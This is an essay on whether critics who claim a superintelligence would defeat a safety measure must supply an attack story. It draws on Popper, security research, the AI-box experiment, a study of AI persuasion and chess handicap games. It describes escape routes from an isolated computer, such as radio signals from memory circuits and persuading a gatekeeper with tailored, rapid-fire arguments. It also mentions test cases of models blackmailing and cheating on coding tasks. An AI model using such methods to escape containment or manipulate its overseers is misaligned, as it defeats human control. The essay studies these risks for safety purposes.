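# Demanding a concrete attack story from those who say a superintelligence would defeat a safety measure

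## The objection, the demand and what would count as a test

People who work on AI safety often disagree about whether a safeguard would hold against a system much more capable than its designers. In a typical exchange, an engineer proposes running a powerful AI system on a computer with no network connection, so that it cannot reach the outside world. A critic objects that a superintelligence would find a way out, and the engineer asks how. The critic admits that she does not know, but says her ignorance proves nothing, because a mind far better than hers at finding ways out would have options that she cannot think of.

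The exchange usually stops there, without either side changing its mind. The engineer suspects that no evidence could ever count against the critic's claim, while the critic suspects the engineer of thinking his computer is secure just because people can't imagine an attack. Both have a point, but how good a point depends on what exactly the critic is claiming and what the engineer wants when he asks "how?"

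*Superintelligence* usually means a system that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task, including planning, persuasion and finding flaws in software. The *measure* is the safeguard in dispute. Here it is the isolated computer, but in other disputes it is a training method or a filter that blocks dangerous outputs. The *circumvention objection* is the critic's claim that a sufficiently intelligent system would defeat the measure, whether or not anyone can say how. The *imagination rejoinder* is her last answer, that our failure to think of an attack is no evidence that a smarter attacker would also fail.

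The engineer may be asking for either a *threat model* or an *attack story*. A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. For the isolated computer, it might be that the system is trying to copy its files to an outside machine, has detailed knowledge of the hardware, and can run any program but cannot touch anything. An attack story also describes the steps by which the system would get the files out, so a critic can have a detailed threat model without having an attack story.

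### The logical form of the objection

Write M for the measure, S for a class of attackers, and R(S) for the set of all attacks within the reach of attackers in that class. The circumvention objection then has the form

∃a ∈ R(S): a defeats M

or, in words, at least one attack within S's reach defeats M. The engineer's claim that M is secure against S is the exact denial:

∀a ∈ R(S): a does not defeat M

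Someone who makes the everyday objection that a superintelligence *would* escape assumes that an attack exists, that the superintelligence would find it, and that it would choose to use it. The last two assumptions matter only if an attack exists, so that claim comes first.

The philosopher of science Karl Popper examined statements of both forms in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He called a claim that something exists, with no limit on where or when, a strictly existential statement. His example is "There are white ravens". One white raven would prove it, but no number of black ravens could refute it, because nobody can search all of space and time. The reverse is true of "All ravens are black", which one white raven would refute but no number of black ravens could prove. Popper took openness to refutation as the mark of a scientific claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's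 *Karl Popper* explains, so he didn't count isolated existential claims as scientific. He objected to the rival criterion, which asks whether we could in principle verify a statement, partly because it would count "unicorns exist" as scientific, an example given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*.

The critic claims that at least one attack in R(S) would succeed, which is like claiming that a white raven exists, and the engineer claims that all of them would fail. If testers try a thousand attacks on the isolated computer and every one fails, they have checked a thousand members of R(S), and nobody knows how many remain. Testers can sometimes check every attack. If the only way to attack a lock is to enter a four-digit code, there are ten thousand possible attacks, and a tester can try them all, or refute the claim that one of a given batch opens the lock by trying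 every code in that batch. But nobody has a complete list of the ways in which computers, training methods and human operators can fail. And when S consists of superintelligences, R(S) contains, by hypothesis, attacks that no human tester could devise.

If a stronger attacker can do whatever a weaker one can, then any attack that works for the weaker one is also available to the stronger one. If a student gets a file off the isolated computer, a superintelligence could too, but if she fails, she has shown only that her own attempts do not work.

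The same asymmetry applies to ordinary computer security. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that seeing a system fail shows it is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. One of his examples is the claim that somebody will guess a six-character bank password. Years of trouble-free use do not refute it, because the guess may still come. Herley reports using a six-character lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. A prediction that something will happen can be refuted only if the person making it sets a time limit.

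Herley makes a similar complaint about the phrase "a sufficiently motivated attacker", which is so elastic that no one can show convincingly that an attacker has met the condition. "Sufficiently intelligent" is just as elastic. If a very capable system tries to leave the isolated computer and fails, the critic can reply that it was not intelligent enough. If she would give that reply whatever happened, then by "superintelligence" she means "whatever would get out", so her claim is true by definition and the engineer learns nothing from it about his computer. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot use the claim that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge to illustrate the general problem. Every Scotsman who goes without sugar supports the claim, but none who takes sugar can refute it as long as nobody has said what makes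 a Scotsman a true one.

The bare objection that a superintelligence would defeat a safety measure applies equally to an isolated computer, an isolated computer in a shielded vault, and a note taped to the screen asking the system to behave. A critic who can say nothing more gives the engineer no reason to prefer the vault to the note. Herley describes the same problem in security advice generally, where a newly imagined attack can justify adding a precaution, no possible observation can justify dropping one, and nobody has a systematic way to rank the precautions that accumulate.

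Some critics would accept that consequence, because they conclude that nobody should build the system in the first place. They then need a broader claim, that for every measure people could adopt, some attack would defeat it. No finite set of observations can establish or refute that claim. People could break ten measures without showing that an eleventh would fail, and if they failed to break the eleventh, an attack nobody had tried might still work. These critics therefore have to support the claim with a general argument about intelligence or safeguards. An attack story against one particular measure can only illustrate that argument.

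### What an answer to "how?" achieves

Suppose the critic answers that the system could switch its memory circuits on and off in a pattern that makes them emit faint radio waves, which a phone in the next room could pick up. Her new claim, "attack A defeats M", is about one specific attack, so the engineer can test it without a superintelligence. He writes the program, places a receiver next door and checks whether the file arrives. If it does, the measure has failed and the critic has proved her original objection.

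Suppose instead that the signal is too weak to carry anything. The engineer has refuted one attack story, but the objection is still correct if any other attack within the attacker's reach would succeed. The critic can propose a second attack and then a third, and the engineer could refute them all and still not have refuted the objection.

This is why some critics regard the question as a trap. The engineer will block whatever attack they propose and come away feeling safer than he should. But he is right to think that he learns something. If capable people have looked hard for an attack and found none, that is some evidence that none exists. The strength of that evidence depends on the *search power* of their effort, meaning the probability that it would have found an attack if one existed. The imagination rejoinder is right that failed attempts do not refute the claim that an attack exists.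 But its literal claim, that they are *no* evidence, is true only when the search had no chance of success.

The engineer can be evasive too. If the radio attack works, he might install a metal enclosure and say that the design had always assumed one. Popper objected to this move in the Marxists of his day, who he thought had saved a refuted theory by adding assumptions after the fact. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, on the model of Popper's philosophy of science and Imre Lakatos's account of mathematics, in which even theorems evolve through proofs and refutations. By that standard, the engineer can honestly add the enclosure as long as he admits that the old measure failed and offers the new one as a fresh claim for others to attack.

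One successful attack doesn't always end the argument in practice, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper held that one genuine counter-instance is logically enough to refute a theory, but that in practice scientists may reasonably doubt whether an apparent counter-instance is genuine. In the radio case, the engineer might protest that nobody is allowed to bring a phone into the next room. Whether he is right depends on the threat model, and if the two sides never wrote one down, they will now argue about what it would have contained.

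Even a written threat model can contain errors that never come to light. Herley observes that a successful attack exposes errors about what an attacker *cannot* do, but nothing exposes errors about what an attacker *can* do. A leak would show that the engineer was wrong to assume no signal could pass through his enclosure, but no event would show that the critic was wrong to assume a superintelligence could get one through. So the person who proposes the measure bears almost all the risk of embarrassment. That may be sensible when the stakes are high, but it explains why proposers find the objection so exasperating.

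### Three strengths of the demand

Someone who asks how a superintelligence would defeat a safety measure may want a working exploit, a plausible mechanism, or a commitment to an observable result. People in these disputes shift between these demands, so a critic who reasonably refuses one can seem to have refused all three.

A working exploit is an attack that someone has actually carried out against the measure. It leaves the least room for argument, and security engineers routinely ask one another for it. But a critic who raises the circumvention objection claims that a superintelligence could carry out an attack that is perhaps beyond any human. If she could produce that attack herself, she would have no need to mention superintelligence. Insisting on an exploit therefore admits only objections about attackers of roughly our own ability. Her failure to supply one is strong evidence against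 the claim that people can break the measure, but weak evidence against the claim that something much cleverer could.

A plausible mechanism is an attack story that nobody has carried out but whose steps others can examine. The radio attack was a plausible mechanism before the engineer built his receiver. Experts can ask whether memory circuits emit enough energy and whether a phone could separate the signal from noise, and they can test a doubtful step by itself. A mechanism helps the engineer mainly because he can see from it which part of the measure to strengthen. The standard's weakness is that competent people can disagree about whether a story is plausible. A vivid story with many steps may also persuade readers, even though each added step is another chance for the attack to fail.

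The critic can commit to an observable result without describing an attack. She says at what level of capability, at what cost or within what time the measure will fail. For the isolated computer, she might say that any system able to find serious unknown flaws in a major operating system without human help will get a file out within thirty days, using less than a million dollars' worth of computing. If such a system tries for thirty days with that budget and the file does not get out, she was wrong. She may have no idea how the file would get out, but people often predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about, as when they back a stronger chess player whose moves they cannot foresee. This situation is known as *Vingean uncertainty*.

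Popper required this kind of commitment from anyone who wanted to claim support from evidence. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". Herley reaches much the same rule for security. He argues that a claim that a precaution helps becomes testable once its advocate states when it should make a visible difference, because that also describes the evidence that would prove the claim false. Herley and van Oorschot add that having to name this evidence forces people to clear up vague terms and hidden assumptions. The critic's hidden assumption is usually in the word "sufficiently", which a commitment obliges her to replace with a number or a task.

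She can fairly reply that nobody should run the experiment at the level of capability where she expects the measure to fail, since confirming her prediction would mean letting a superintelligence escape. She can still make predictions about milder conditions. If she believes that intelligence defeats isolation in general, she should expect escaping from a deliberately weakened version of the computer to take less effort as AI systems improve, and she can say how much less. If the effort did not fall, that would count against her general view, though it would not strictly refute her claim about superintelligence.

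Popper argued that an existential claim which is untestable alone can become part of something testable when a general theory implies both it and other things that people can check. His example was the element with atomic number 72, now called hafnium. Chemists had looked for it in vain when they had little to work with beyond the bare statement that it existed. They found it after the physicist Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. A critic with no attack story may be in a similar position. If her objection follows from a theory about how complex systems fail, that theory should have consequences for existing systems, and the engineer can ask for those without asking her to outwit his computer.

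### The charge of unfalsifiability

The best-known recent complaint of this sort is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the company Mechanize. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long argued that superintelligence would cause human extinction. The founders say a prediction about superintelligence should follow from a theory that has evidence behind it, but they call it unreasonable to demand an existing unfriendly superintelligence as proof. They write that a theory of how AI systems learn is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones.

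The theory they have in mind concerns what AI systems want. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that current training methods produce systems with preferences alien to ours, and that such systems, once they had the power, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The circumvention objection concerns what a system could do to a given safeguard if it tried. A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Someone might expect AI systems to turn out friendly but doubt that an isolated computer would hold an unfriendly one, or expect alien preferences but think the computer escape-proof. Quoting the essay therefore does not show that the circumvention objection is unfalsifiable.

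The essay's argument is also less simple than its title suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares list evidence from existing systems, including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are recognisably human and so are evidence against alien drives. They add that the theory would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. If those observations count against the theory, then it does make predictions about earlier systems. The remaining charge concerns the conduct of Yudkowsky and Soares, who are accused of repeatedly declaring their views compatible with whatever happened without having said in advance what would have counted against them. Popper's rule about laying down criteria beforehand applies directly to that conduct,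 and it applies to claims about circumventing safety measures as much as to claims about motives.

One part of the essay bears directly on safeguards. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their ideas only before an AI system is strong enough to overpower them, but the ideas have to work after that point, on the first try. If so, every test of a measure uses a weaker attacker than the one it must eventually stop. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a long continuum between powerless systems and unstoppable ones. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily switch the company off and it could not easily take over the world. They expect developers to encounter AI systems of middling power, see their safeguards fail in survivable ways, and improve them. The two sides disagree about how far evidence from weaker attackers applies to stronger ones.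 A gradual rise in capability would give engineers many chances to watch a measure fail, but a measure's success against one generation still would not prove that it will survive the next.

Defenders of the pessimistic view also answer that rival predictions are equally falsifiable. Suppose one person predicts that a measure will hold against a superintelligence, another predicts that it will fail, and both expect it to hold against everything available today. Then we can't use today's observations to decide between them, and anyone who rejects the pessimistic prediction as untestable should reject the optimistic one too. People can still argue that one prediction is more likely for other reasons, provided they give those reasons.

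As a reply to the inference from "unfalsifiable" to "false", this seems to me... correct.

The two predictions are symmetrical in what they imply about the present, but not in their logical form. One successful escape would refute the optimist, but no number of failed escapes would refute the pessimist unless she had named a capability, a cost or a date. Failed escapes can still be evidence against her view. If she thinks an escape is fairly likely within a year and none happens despite serious attempts, she should become somewhat less confident, and the optimist somewhat more.

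The symmetry also ends whenever the two sides disagree about something that can be observed sooner. An astronomer who predicts an asteroid impact can usually say where the asteroid will appear in the sky next month, and people would distrust one who could not. Pessimists answer that some endpoints are easier to predict than the path to them, just as a chemist may know where a reaction will settle without knowing its intermediate stages. Both kinds of case exist, but the chemist relies on a well-tested theory of equilibrium. The two sides dispute whether anyone has a comparable theory of intelligence and safeguards. Calling a claim unfalsifiable does not settle that dispute, or who should bear the burden of proof before a developer switches the system on.

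Actual disputes are easier to judge than the engineer's and the critic's, because in them people proposed particular measures and other people did or did not break them. Four questions bring out what each one can teach:

- What was the measure, and against which attackers was it supposed to hold?
- What did the doubters' opponents demand: a working exploit, a plausible mechanism, or a commitment to an observable result?
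- What did the doubters supply, whether an attack story, a general argument, a bare result, or nothing?
- What did the outcome show about the measure, and about attackers stronger than the ones who tried?

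## The AI-box experiment: a result without a published method

An isolated computer is of little use unless somebody can read what the AI on it writes. The usual proposal therefore leaves one text channel open to the programmers, who keep the AI isolated until they are convinced it is safe. However well the computer is isolated, the measure also depends on a human gatekeeper who talks to the AI and has resolved not to release it.

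Yudkowsky kept meeting people who thought such a gatekeeper would keep the AI contained. When he told them that a transhuman AI, one smarter than any human, would talk its way out, they answered that they could always just say no. He summarised their position as "I can't imagine how even a real transhuman AI could persuade me", if the gatekeeper had firmly decided beforehand not to release it. In 2002 he stopped arguing about what such an AI might say and offered to play the AI himself.

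If Yudkowsky could win, any superintelligence at least as persuasive as he is could win too, but a loss would show only that he had failed.

### The rules

Two people, one playing the AI and the other the gatekeeper, talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper has not released the AI by the end, the AI player pays him a small sum ($10 in the first game and $20 in the second).

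The AI player may lie, manipulate and make threats within the fiction, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily releases the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "you are out" doesn't count, and neither does persuading him to accept the blueprint for a dangerous machine, even if a real AI could use it to escape.

The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but he may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and he may drop out of character to do so. He alone makes the decision and may not consult friends. The AI player decides what is true in the story, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer and receives one, he cannot claim that it killed the patients. He can still say he doesn't care and keep the AI in the box. Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

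Yudkowsky wrote down most of these rules after the first two games, for which the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. He says he followed the AI player's rules in both games anyway, and that he wishes he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's.

### The record

Yudkowsky (2002) announced the two games and the suggested protocol in *AI-Box Experiments* on 6 July. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reports that he won both, then played three more against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could get out. He won the first of those, lost the next two and stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. The three later challengers struck him as curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them, so by his own account only the first two games tested his original claim.

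Other people took up the game, many of them on LessWrong, a discussion forum where Yudkowsky was a prominent writer. The fullest reports come from a member who calls himself Tuxedage. His *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes two wins, but only one was as the AI; the other was as the gatekeeper. Datawitch's more recent *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes the game from the losing side.

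| AI player | Gatekeeper | Outcome | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | Released | March 2002, $10 |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | Released | July 2002, $20 |
| Yudkowsky | Three paying challengers | Released once, held twice | Offers of thousands of dollars |
| Tuxedage | Leotal | Held | About six hours |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Held | AI player conceded after 80 minutes |
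| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | Released | $20 to play, $40 more for a win |
| Tuxedage | Alexei | Held | $300 to play, $750 for a win |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous | Held | Same stakes, five hours |
| Ra | Datawitch | Released | No money, about four hours |

After these games Tuxedage reported another win and put his record at three wins and three losses. He did not say whether that total includes his win as gatekeeper. If it does, he won two of five games as the AI; otherwise, he won three of six.

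Justin Corwin ran the largest series, with 26 trials. According to a summary on the AI Alignment Forum, he and Yudkowsky both got out in many trials but not all. Corwin set no time limit and approached his subjects himself, whereas Yudkowsky's subjects had come to him.

Nobody knows how many other games people have played. Tuxedage at first believed that he and Yudkowsky were the only AI players who had won, out of a great many attempts, and then added a link to another AI win. He considered a gatekeeper win the normal result.

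### Why the winners keep quiet

Yudkowsky explains the secrecy in the experiment's rules. As long as doubters don't know what happened to the gatekeeper, he writes, they "can't argue themselves into believing it wouldn't happen to them".

Suppose Yudkowsky had published a transcript in which the gatekeeper gave in because the AI offered to cure his dying mother. A reader whose mother is healthy would say the offer would not have persuaded him. An engineer might add a rule that nobody with a sick relative may serve as gatekeeper. Both could be right about that attack and still be wrong to feel safe, because the AI player would have tried something else on a different gatekeeper.

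The mistake is partly about the order of two quantifiers. Write g for a gatekeeper and a for an attack. The critic of boxing claims

∀g ∃a: a persuades g

which means that every gatekeeper has some weakness, perhaps a different one in each case. The reader of the transcript has refuted, at most,

∃a ∀g: a persuades g

which means that one argument works on everybody. Hardly anyone believes the second claim. Tuxedage doubts that any easy, universal trigger exists and looks for the one that fits his opponent. Before he played SoundLogic he researched the man's ethics and his opinions on AI, then drew up a script of thirty to forty lines of attack, of which he expected to have time for seven or eight. Asked how many of his arguments he had tailored to SoundLogic, he would say only that the percentage was high. One reader of his report remarked that people who can defeat a particular tactic come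 to think they can defeat the tactician.

The same reasoning applies to safety measures that don't involve a human. The metal enclosure blocks the radio signal but no other way out of the computer, so it doesn't weaken the general claim that some attack would succeed. Some critics therefore regard the engineer's question "how?" as a trap.

But a patch can also improve a safety measure, and the box games provide some evidence of this. Before his last two losses, Tuxedage had published a lot of general advice on how to play the AI, though never his actual arguments. His anonymous opponent read it, guessed the techniques that relied on surprise, and said afterwards that he might well have given in without those hints. Tuxedage agreed that he lost because of the hints, and expected the odds to be against him from then on. He had few enough attacks that disclosure made a good part of them ineffective.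 A superintelligence might have far more, but that is the point in dispute, and keeping a human player's methods secret can't settle it.

Someone eventually published a transcript, titled *ai box log*, in which the AI stayed in the box. Readers argued over whether one of the players had kept to the spirit of the game and whether an AI should be allowed to predict lottery numbers. One observed that the box had been an adequate safety measure in this conversation. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid roughly this sort of discussion, but because this AI lost, the discussion can't show how people would have received a winning argument.

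### What secrecy costs

Outsiders have to consider that a gatekeeper might have released the AI for some reason other than an irresistible argument. The AI player might have paid him, or he might have thought that a reported escape would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously. Yudkowsky denies having bribed anyone or broken the spirit of the game, and his rules forbid the AI player to use real-world considerations of any kind. But the rules can't prevent a gatekeeper from deciding on his own that a reported escape would do some good.

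These possibilities limit how much evidence a reported win can provide. Let ε be the probability that a game would produce a reported win even if no human could genuinely persuade a determined gatekeeper. One report can then multiply the odds in favour of genuine persuasion by at most 1/ε, so someone who puts ε at one in ten should raise his odds by no more than a factor of ten. More wins add evidence, but less than they would if each were independent, since the same motive could influence several games among people who share a worry about AI.

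Players can lower ε without publishing the conversation by letting someone else read the log. Tuxedage showed the log of his win against SoundLogic to Leotal, who had beaten him in an earlier game, and Leotal confirmed that the players had followed the rules. Alexei did the same check for the anonymous game. Both checkers came from the same small circle of players, and Tuxedage called Leotal only "sorta independent". A commenter on Datawitch's post suggested going further by having a trusted third party read the log and answer a few set questions, such as whether the AI player had offered a bribe. The cryptographer Hal Finney proposed that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could see how firm his resolve was.

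Secrecy also changes the safety measure being tested. Datawitch defends the secrecy rule because the conversation included things Datawitch would not want on a public forum, and would probably have gone differently if the players had expected an audience. A commenter added that a gatekeeper who knows the log will appear online has a strong incentive not to become known as the person who gave in. A laboratory that kept a dangerous AI in a box could record every word and have other people read it the same day. The games therefore tested an unobserved gatekeeper, which is a weaker safeguard than a laboratory could use.

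Defenders of boxing can fairly complain that they are told of a weakness but denied the chance to fix it. Alexei tried to fix one he could think of. He realised that he might feel obliged to release an AI if the story said its builders had taken impossibly good care to make it friendly, so he asked for the gatekeeper, rather than the AI player, to decide what was true in the story. He won, and believed that he would have lost under the original rules. But his win is weak evidence that the change helped, because Alexei also had to leave as soon as the time was up, and Tuxedage thought that he himself could have won with more time.

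### What the wins establish

If even one of the reported releases was genuine, a person who had firmly resolved to keep the AI in the box let it out after a few hours of typed conversation with another human. That would show only that some gatekeepers can be persuaded, but it would be enough to refute the view that anyone with enough resolve is immune.

It also shows how little a gatekeeper learns by asking himself what could persuade him. SoundLogic wanted to play because he couldn't imagine what kind of argument might work on him. He put Tuxedage's chances of winning at 1 per cent, or 10 per cent after hearing about earlier games. Datawitch thought it was impossible to lose to anyone short of a superintelligence. Yudkowsky argues in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that when someone can't think of an argument that would convince him, his brain has searched for a path and not yet found one.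 In the previous section's terms, that search had very little power, because the people who ran it had often spent only a few minutes on it and were looking for weaknesses in their own minds, which they were least able to see from outside.

The AI players overrated themselves as well. Tuxedage gave himself a 90 per cent chance against Alexei, before the rule change, and 85 per cent against the anonymous gatekeeper. If those estimates were right, he had only about a one in seventy chance of losing both games. The gatekeepers, who had put his chances at 2 per cent and below 1 per cent, both won, but both said it had been close.

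The reported games are too few, and their players too selectively chosen, to give a success rate. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample of possible gatekeepers, three releases in five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. But his first two opponents volunteered because they were sure they could not lose, and Tuxedage chose his last two reported opponents by taking the highest bids. People who win as gatekeeper may also see little reason to write about it, as a commenter who had won in that role pointed out under Datawitch's post. Yudkowsky's two losses came in the games for serious money, which might mean that people resist better when giving in costs them money, but his third win came from the same series. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

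The wins are also not evidence that an AI could persuade a committee. The proposal that started the argument gave the AI a channel to more than one programmer, but in the game one gatekeeper decides alone. Yudkowsky listed several variants that he had not tried and left them to anyone with more time. In one, a majority of a committee must agree, and in another, a gatekeeper can report the AI's secret approaches to his colleagues. The wins are also not evidence against a box that limits the AI to a few words a day, or one in which the operators wipe the AI's memory after every question.

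Critics often object that the gatekeeper knows there is no AI at the other end, so he loses only $10 by giving in, without endangering the world. That surely makes it easier to give in, but it also removes the best reasons to do so, since the AI player can't really cure anyone. Datawitch adds that a real gatekeeper would face a much cleverer opponent, in eight-hour shifts. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences.

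### Persuasion by a published method

Yudkowsky had to play the AI himself in 2002 because no machine could. Researchers can now measure how persuasive real systems are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

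The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 87 of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters helped to choose the topics, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers moved it by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the AI systems. When the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments, none was above the AI average.

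In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 per cent of the bonus, while the AI increased them by 21.3 per cent.

Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for the mechanism, which is where their work differs most from the box games. They gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. The coaching produced no statistically significant improvement. When they then limited the AI to the debaters' own pace, with replies of roughly 50 words sent after about a minute and a half, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The average number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation had fallen from about 37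 to 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, that number predicted how far opinions moved, while whether the claims were true mattered much less.

An engineer could use this to protect a gatekeeper by making the AI write slowly and briefly. Tuxedage had described his own approach as rapid-fire argument that gave the gatekeeper no time to think. The slowed-down AI was still about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and another system might use methods that do not depend on speed, but anyone can test this measure. The researchers, too, withheld most of their transcripts, partly because other people could use them to train more persuasive models. They released 24 examples along with their prompts, data and code, so outsiders can check the main findings without reading the rest.

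These results are still far from showing that an AI could persuade someone to release it. The participants had not resolved in advance to resist, did not know that they might be defending anything, and had at most £1 to lose. A 13-point shift in average opinion on a policy is weak evidence of how often somebody will do the one thing he has promised not to do. The most relevant figure in the study is for people who initially opposed the proposal they discussed. After talking to the AI, 48 per cent of them supported it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders. Even these participants were only changing an opinion, which nobody had instructed them to keep.

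In other respects the study probably understates what a boxed AI could do. The systems had minutes instead of hours, and they were instructed to supply information, not to find and exploit a particular person's weaknesses. The effects also faded. When the researchers retested the participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could detect no effect on a new decision to give. Fading would matter a great deal in an election campaign, but much less for a boxed AI, which only has to persuade its gatekeeper for long enough to be released. When SoundLogic was later asked whether he stood by his decision to release the AI, he thought it over and said that he didn't, but a real AI would have been out for some time by then.

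## Chess engines: predicting the winner but not the moves

Doubters could suspect the winners of the box games of hiding something, but chess offers a version of the same argument in which nobody hides anything. An amateur playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can't say which moves will beat her, because anyone who could predict all of a stronger player's moves could play as well by making them. She can still be nearly certain of losing, and an onlooker who refused to believe her until she named the moves would be unreasonable. Critics of safety measures think the engineer is unreasonable in the same way when he asks how a superintelligence would get out. This is the strongest form of the imagination rejoinder, because the amateur has a positive reason to expect defeat and isn't just pleading ignorance.

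Her state of mind is Vingean uncertainty. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a greatly amplified mind and got a rejection letter telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. As an agent becomes more capable, an observer grows less sure what it will do next and surer where it will end up. The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book applies this to AI systems that act in the world, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*

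The amateur can forecast the result much better than the moves that produce it. Suppose that before each of Stockfish's moves she writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is, and that a second program picks its moves at random using her probabilities. She would give the same probabilities for either program's next move, but she expects to beat only the second program. If it makes a move she thought was bad, the move probably is bad, whereas if Stockfish makes such a move, she has probably missed something.

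Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote, has an entry titled *Cognitive uncontainability* that gives a broader term, "cognitively uncontainable", for agents whose strategies we can't foresee. An agent can be cognitively uncontainable because it is smarter than us or because it searches among options that people rarely consider. In the second case it may be less competent than we are overall, so an AI system that keeps surprising its designers won't necessarily defeat them.

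The entry also defines a strong form, in which the agent knows facts we don't and uses them in strategies we wouldn't recognise as successful even if we saw them in advance. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might think of running river water over its surfaces. If he were shown a sketch of an air conditioner, he wouldn't see why it should work, because he wouldn't know the physics it relies on.

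If superintelligences are uncontainable in this strong sense, a critic could give the engineer a correct attack story and have it rejected as implausible. That counts against demanding a plausible mechanism, but much less against a proposer's other possible demands, such as a demonstration or a bet. The medieval householder would feel the cold air once somebody switched the machine on, and he could bet on the room's temperature beforehand without understanding the sketch.

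### A forecast that can fail

The amateur's belief is easy to test. Chess organisations rate players by the Elo system, in which the difference between two ratings implies an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. If player a has rating R_a and player b has rating R_b, then a's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400))

If player a is 800 points stronger than player b, the exponent is −800/400 = −2, so E = 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over 100 games, a should score about 99 points. If b scored 20, we could tell that the forecast was wrong without having predicted any moves.

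Such forecasts become less reliable when the gap in ratings is very large. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess* (2023), an amateur who writes as titotal put his own rating at about 1,100 and Stockfish 14's at 3,549. The Elo formula gives him one chance in 1.3 million. He thought his real chances were even lower, roughly equal to the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

A rating also has meaning only within the pool of players where it was earned. Engines get most of their ratings by playing other engines, and people get theirs by playing other people, so comparing the two depends on the few results that connect the pools. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) rates one version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine about as strong as Stockfish, at around 3,050 on the human scale. That figure comes from Leela's 59 per cent score against a version of Stockfish that someone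 else had compared with human players. Human pools also differ from one another. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), one set of games gives the same program a rating of 2,582 on the international federation FIDE's scale for blitz (fast chess), 2,860 on the website Lichess and 3,036 on Chess.com.

Engines still beat people in even games. Marcogio9 (2024) remarks in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* that for more than 20 years, matches between people and engines have been too one-sided to interest anyone.

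### When skill runs out

Arbital gives tic-tac-toe as the exception to unpredictability, because anyone who knows the basic strategies can force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent. It adds that this guarantee applies only to the abstract game, while any computer playing it is part of a much more complicated world. A machine that could turn some of its transistors into a radio, for example, might reach the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player.

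The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a more ambitious argument in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective. He imagines playing chess against an opponent a hundred times smarter than any human at every task, but with only a king and pawns. Although Hoel is not a practised player, he expects he would win easily by trading piece for piece. He thinks a 30-second head start would probably be enough for great human players to win consistently at the computer strategy game StarCraft. He compares conquering the world from inside one computer to starting StarCraft with a single drone on a map already covered with the enemy's bases.

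He is surely right about the king and pawns. But the example doesn't show how large a handicap has to be for the stronger player to lose, and people have guessed badly about smaller ones. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, valued a pawn at about 200 rating points. It concluded that DeepMind's AlphaZero would drop from about 3,500 to about 1,500 without its queen, so that an ordinary grandmaster "should reliably crush" it.

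titotal tried the experiment himself. Stockfish beat him only once in ten games when it started without its queen. Without two bishops it won about half the time. He expected to manage against a missing rook as well, but he needed some 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win, and with only a knight missing he lost every time. He concluded that some imbalance of resources will always be too great for any intelligence to overcome.

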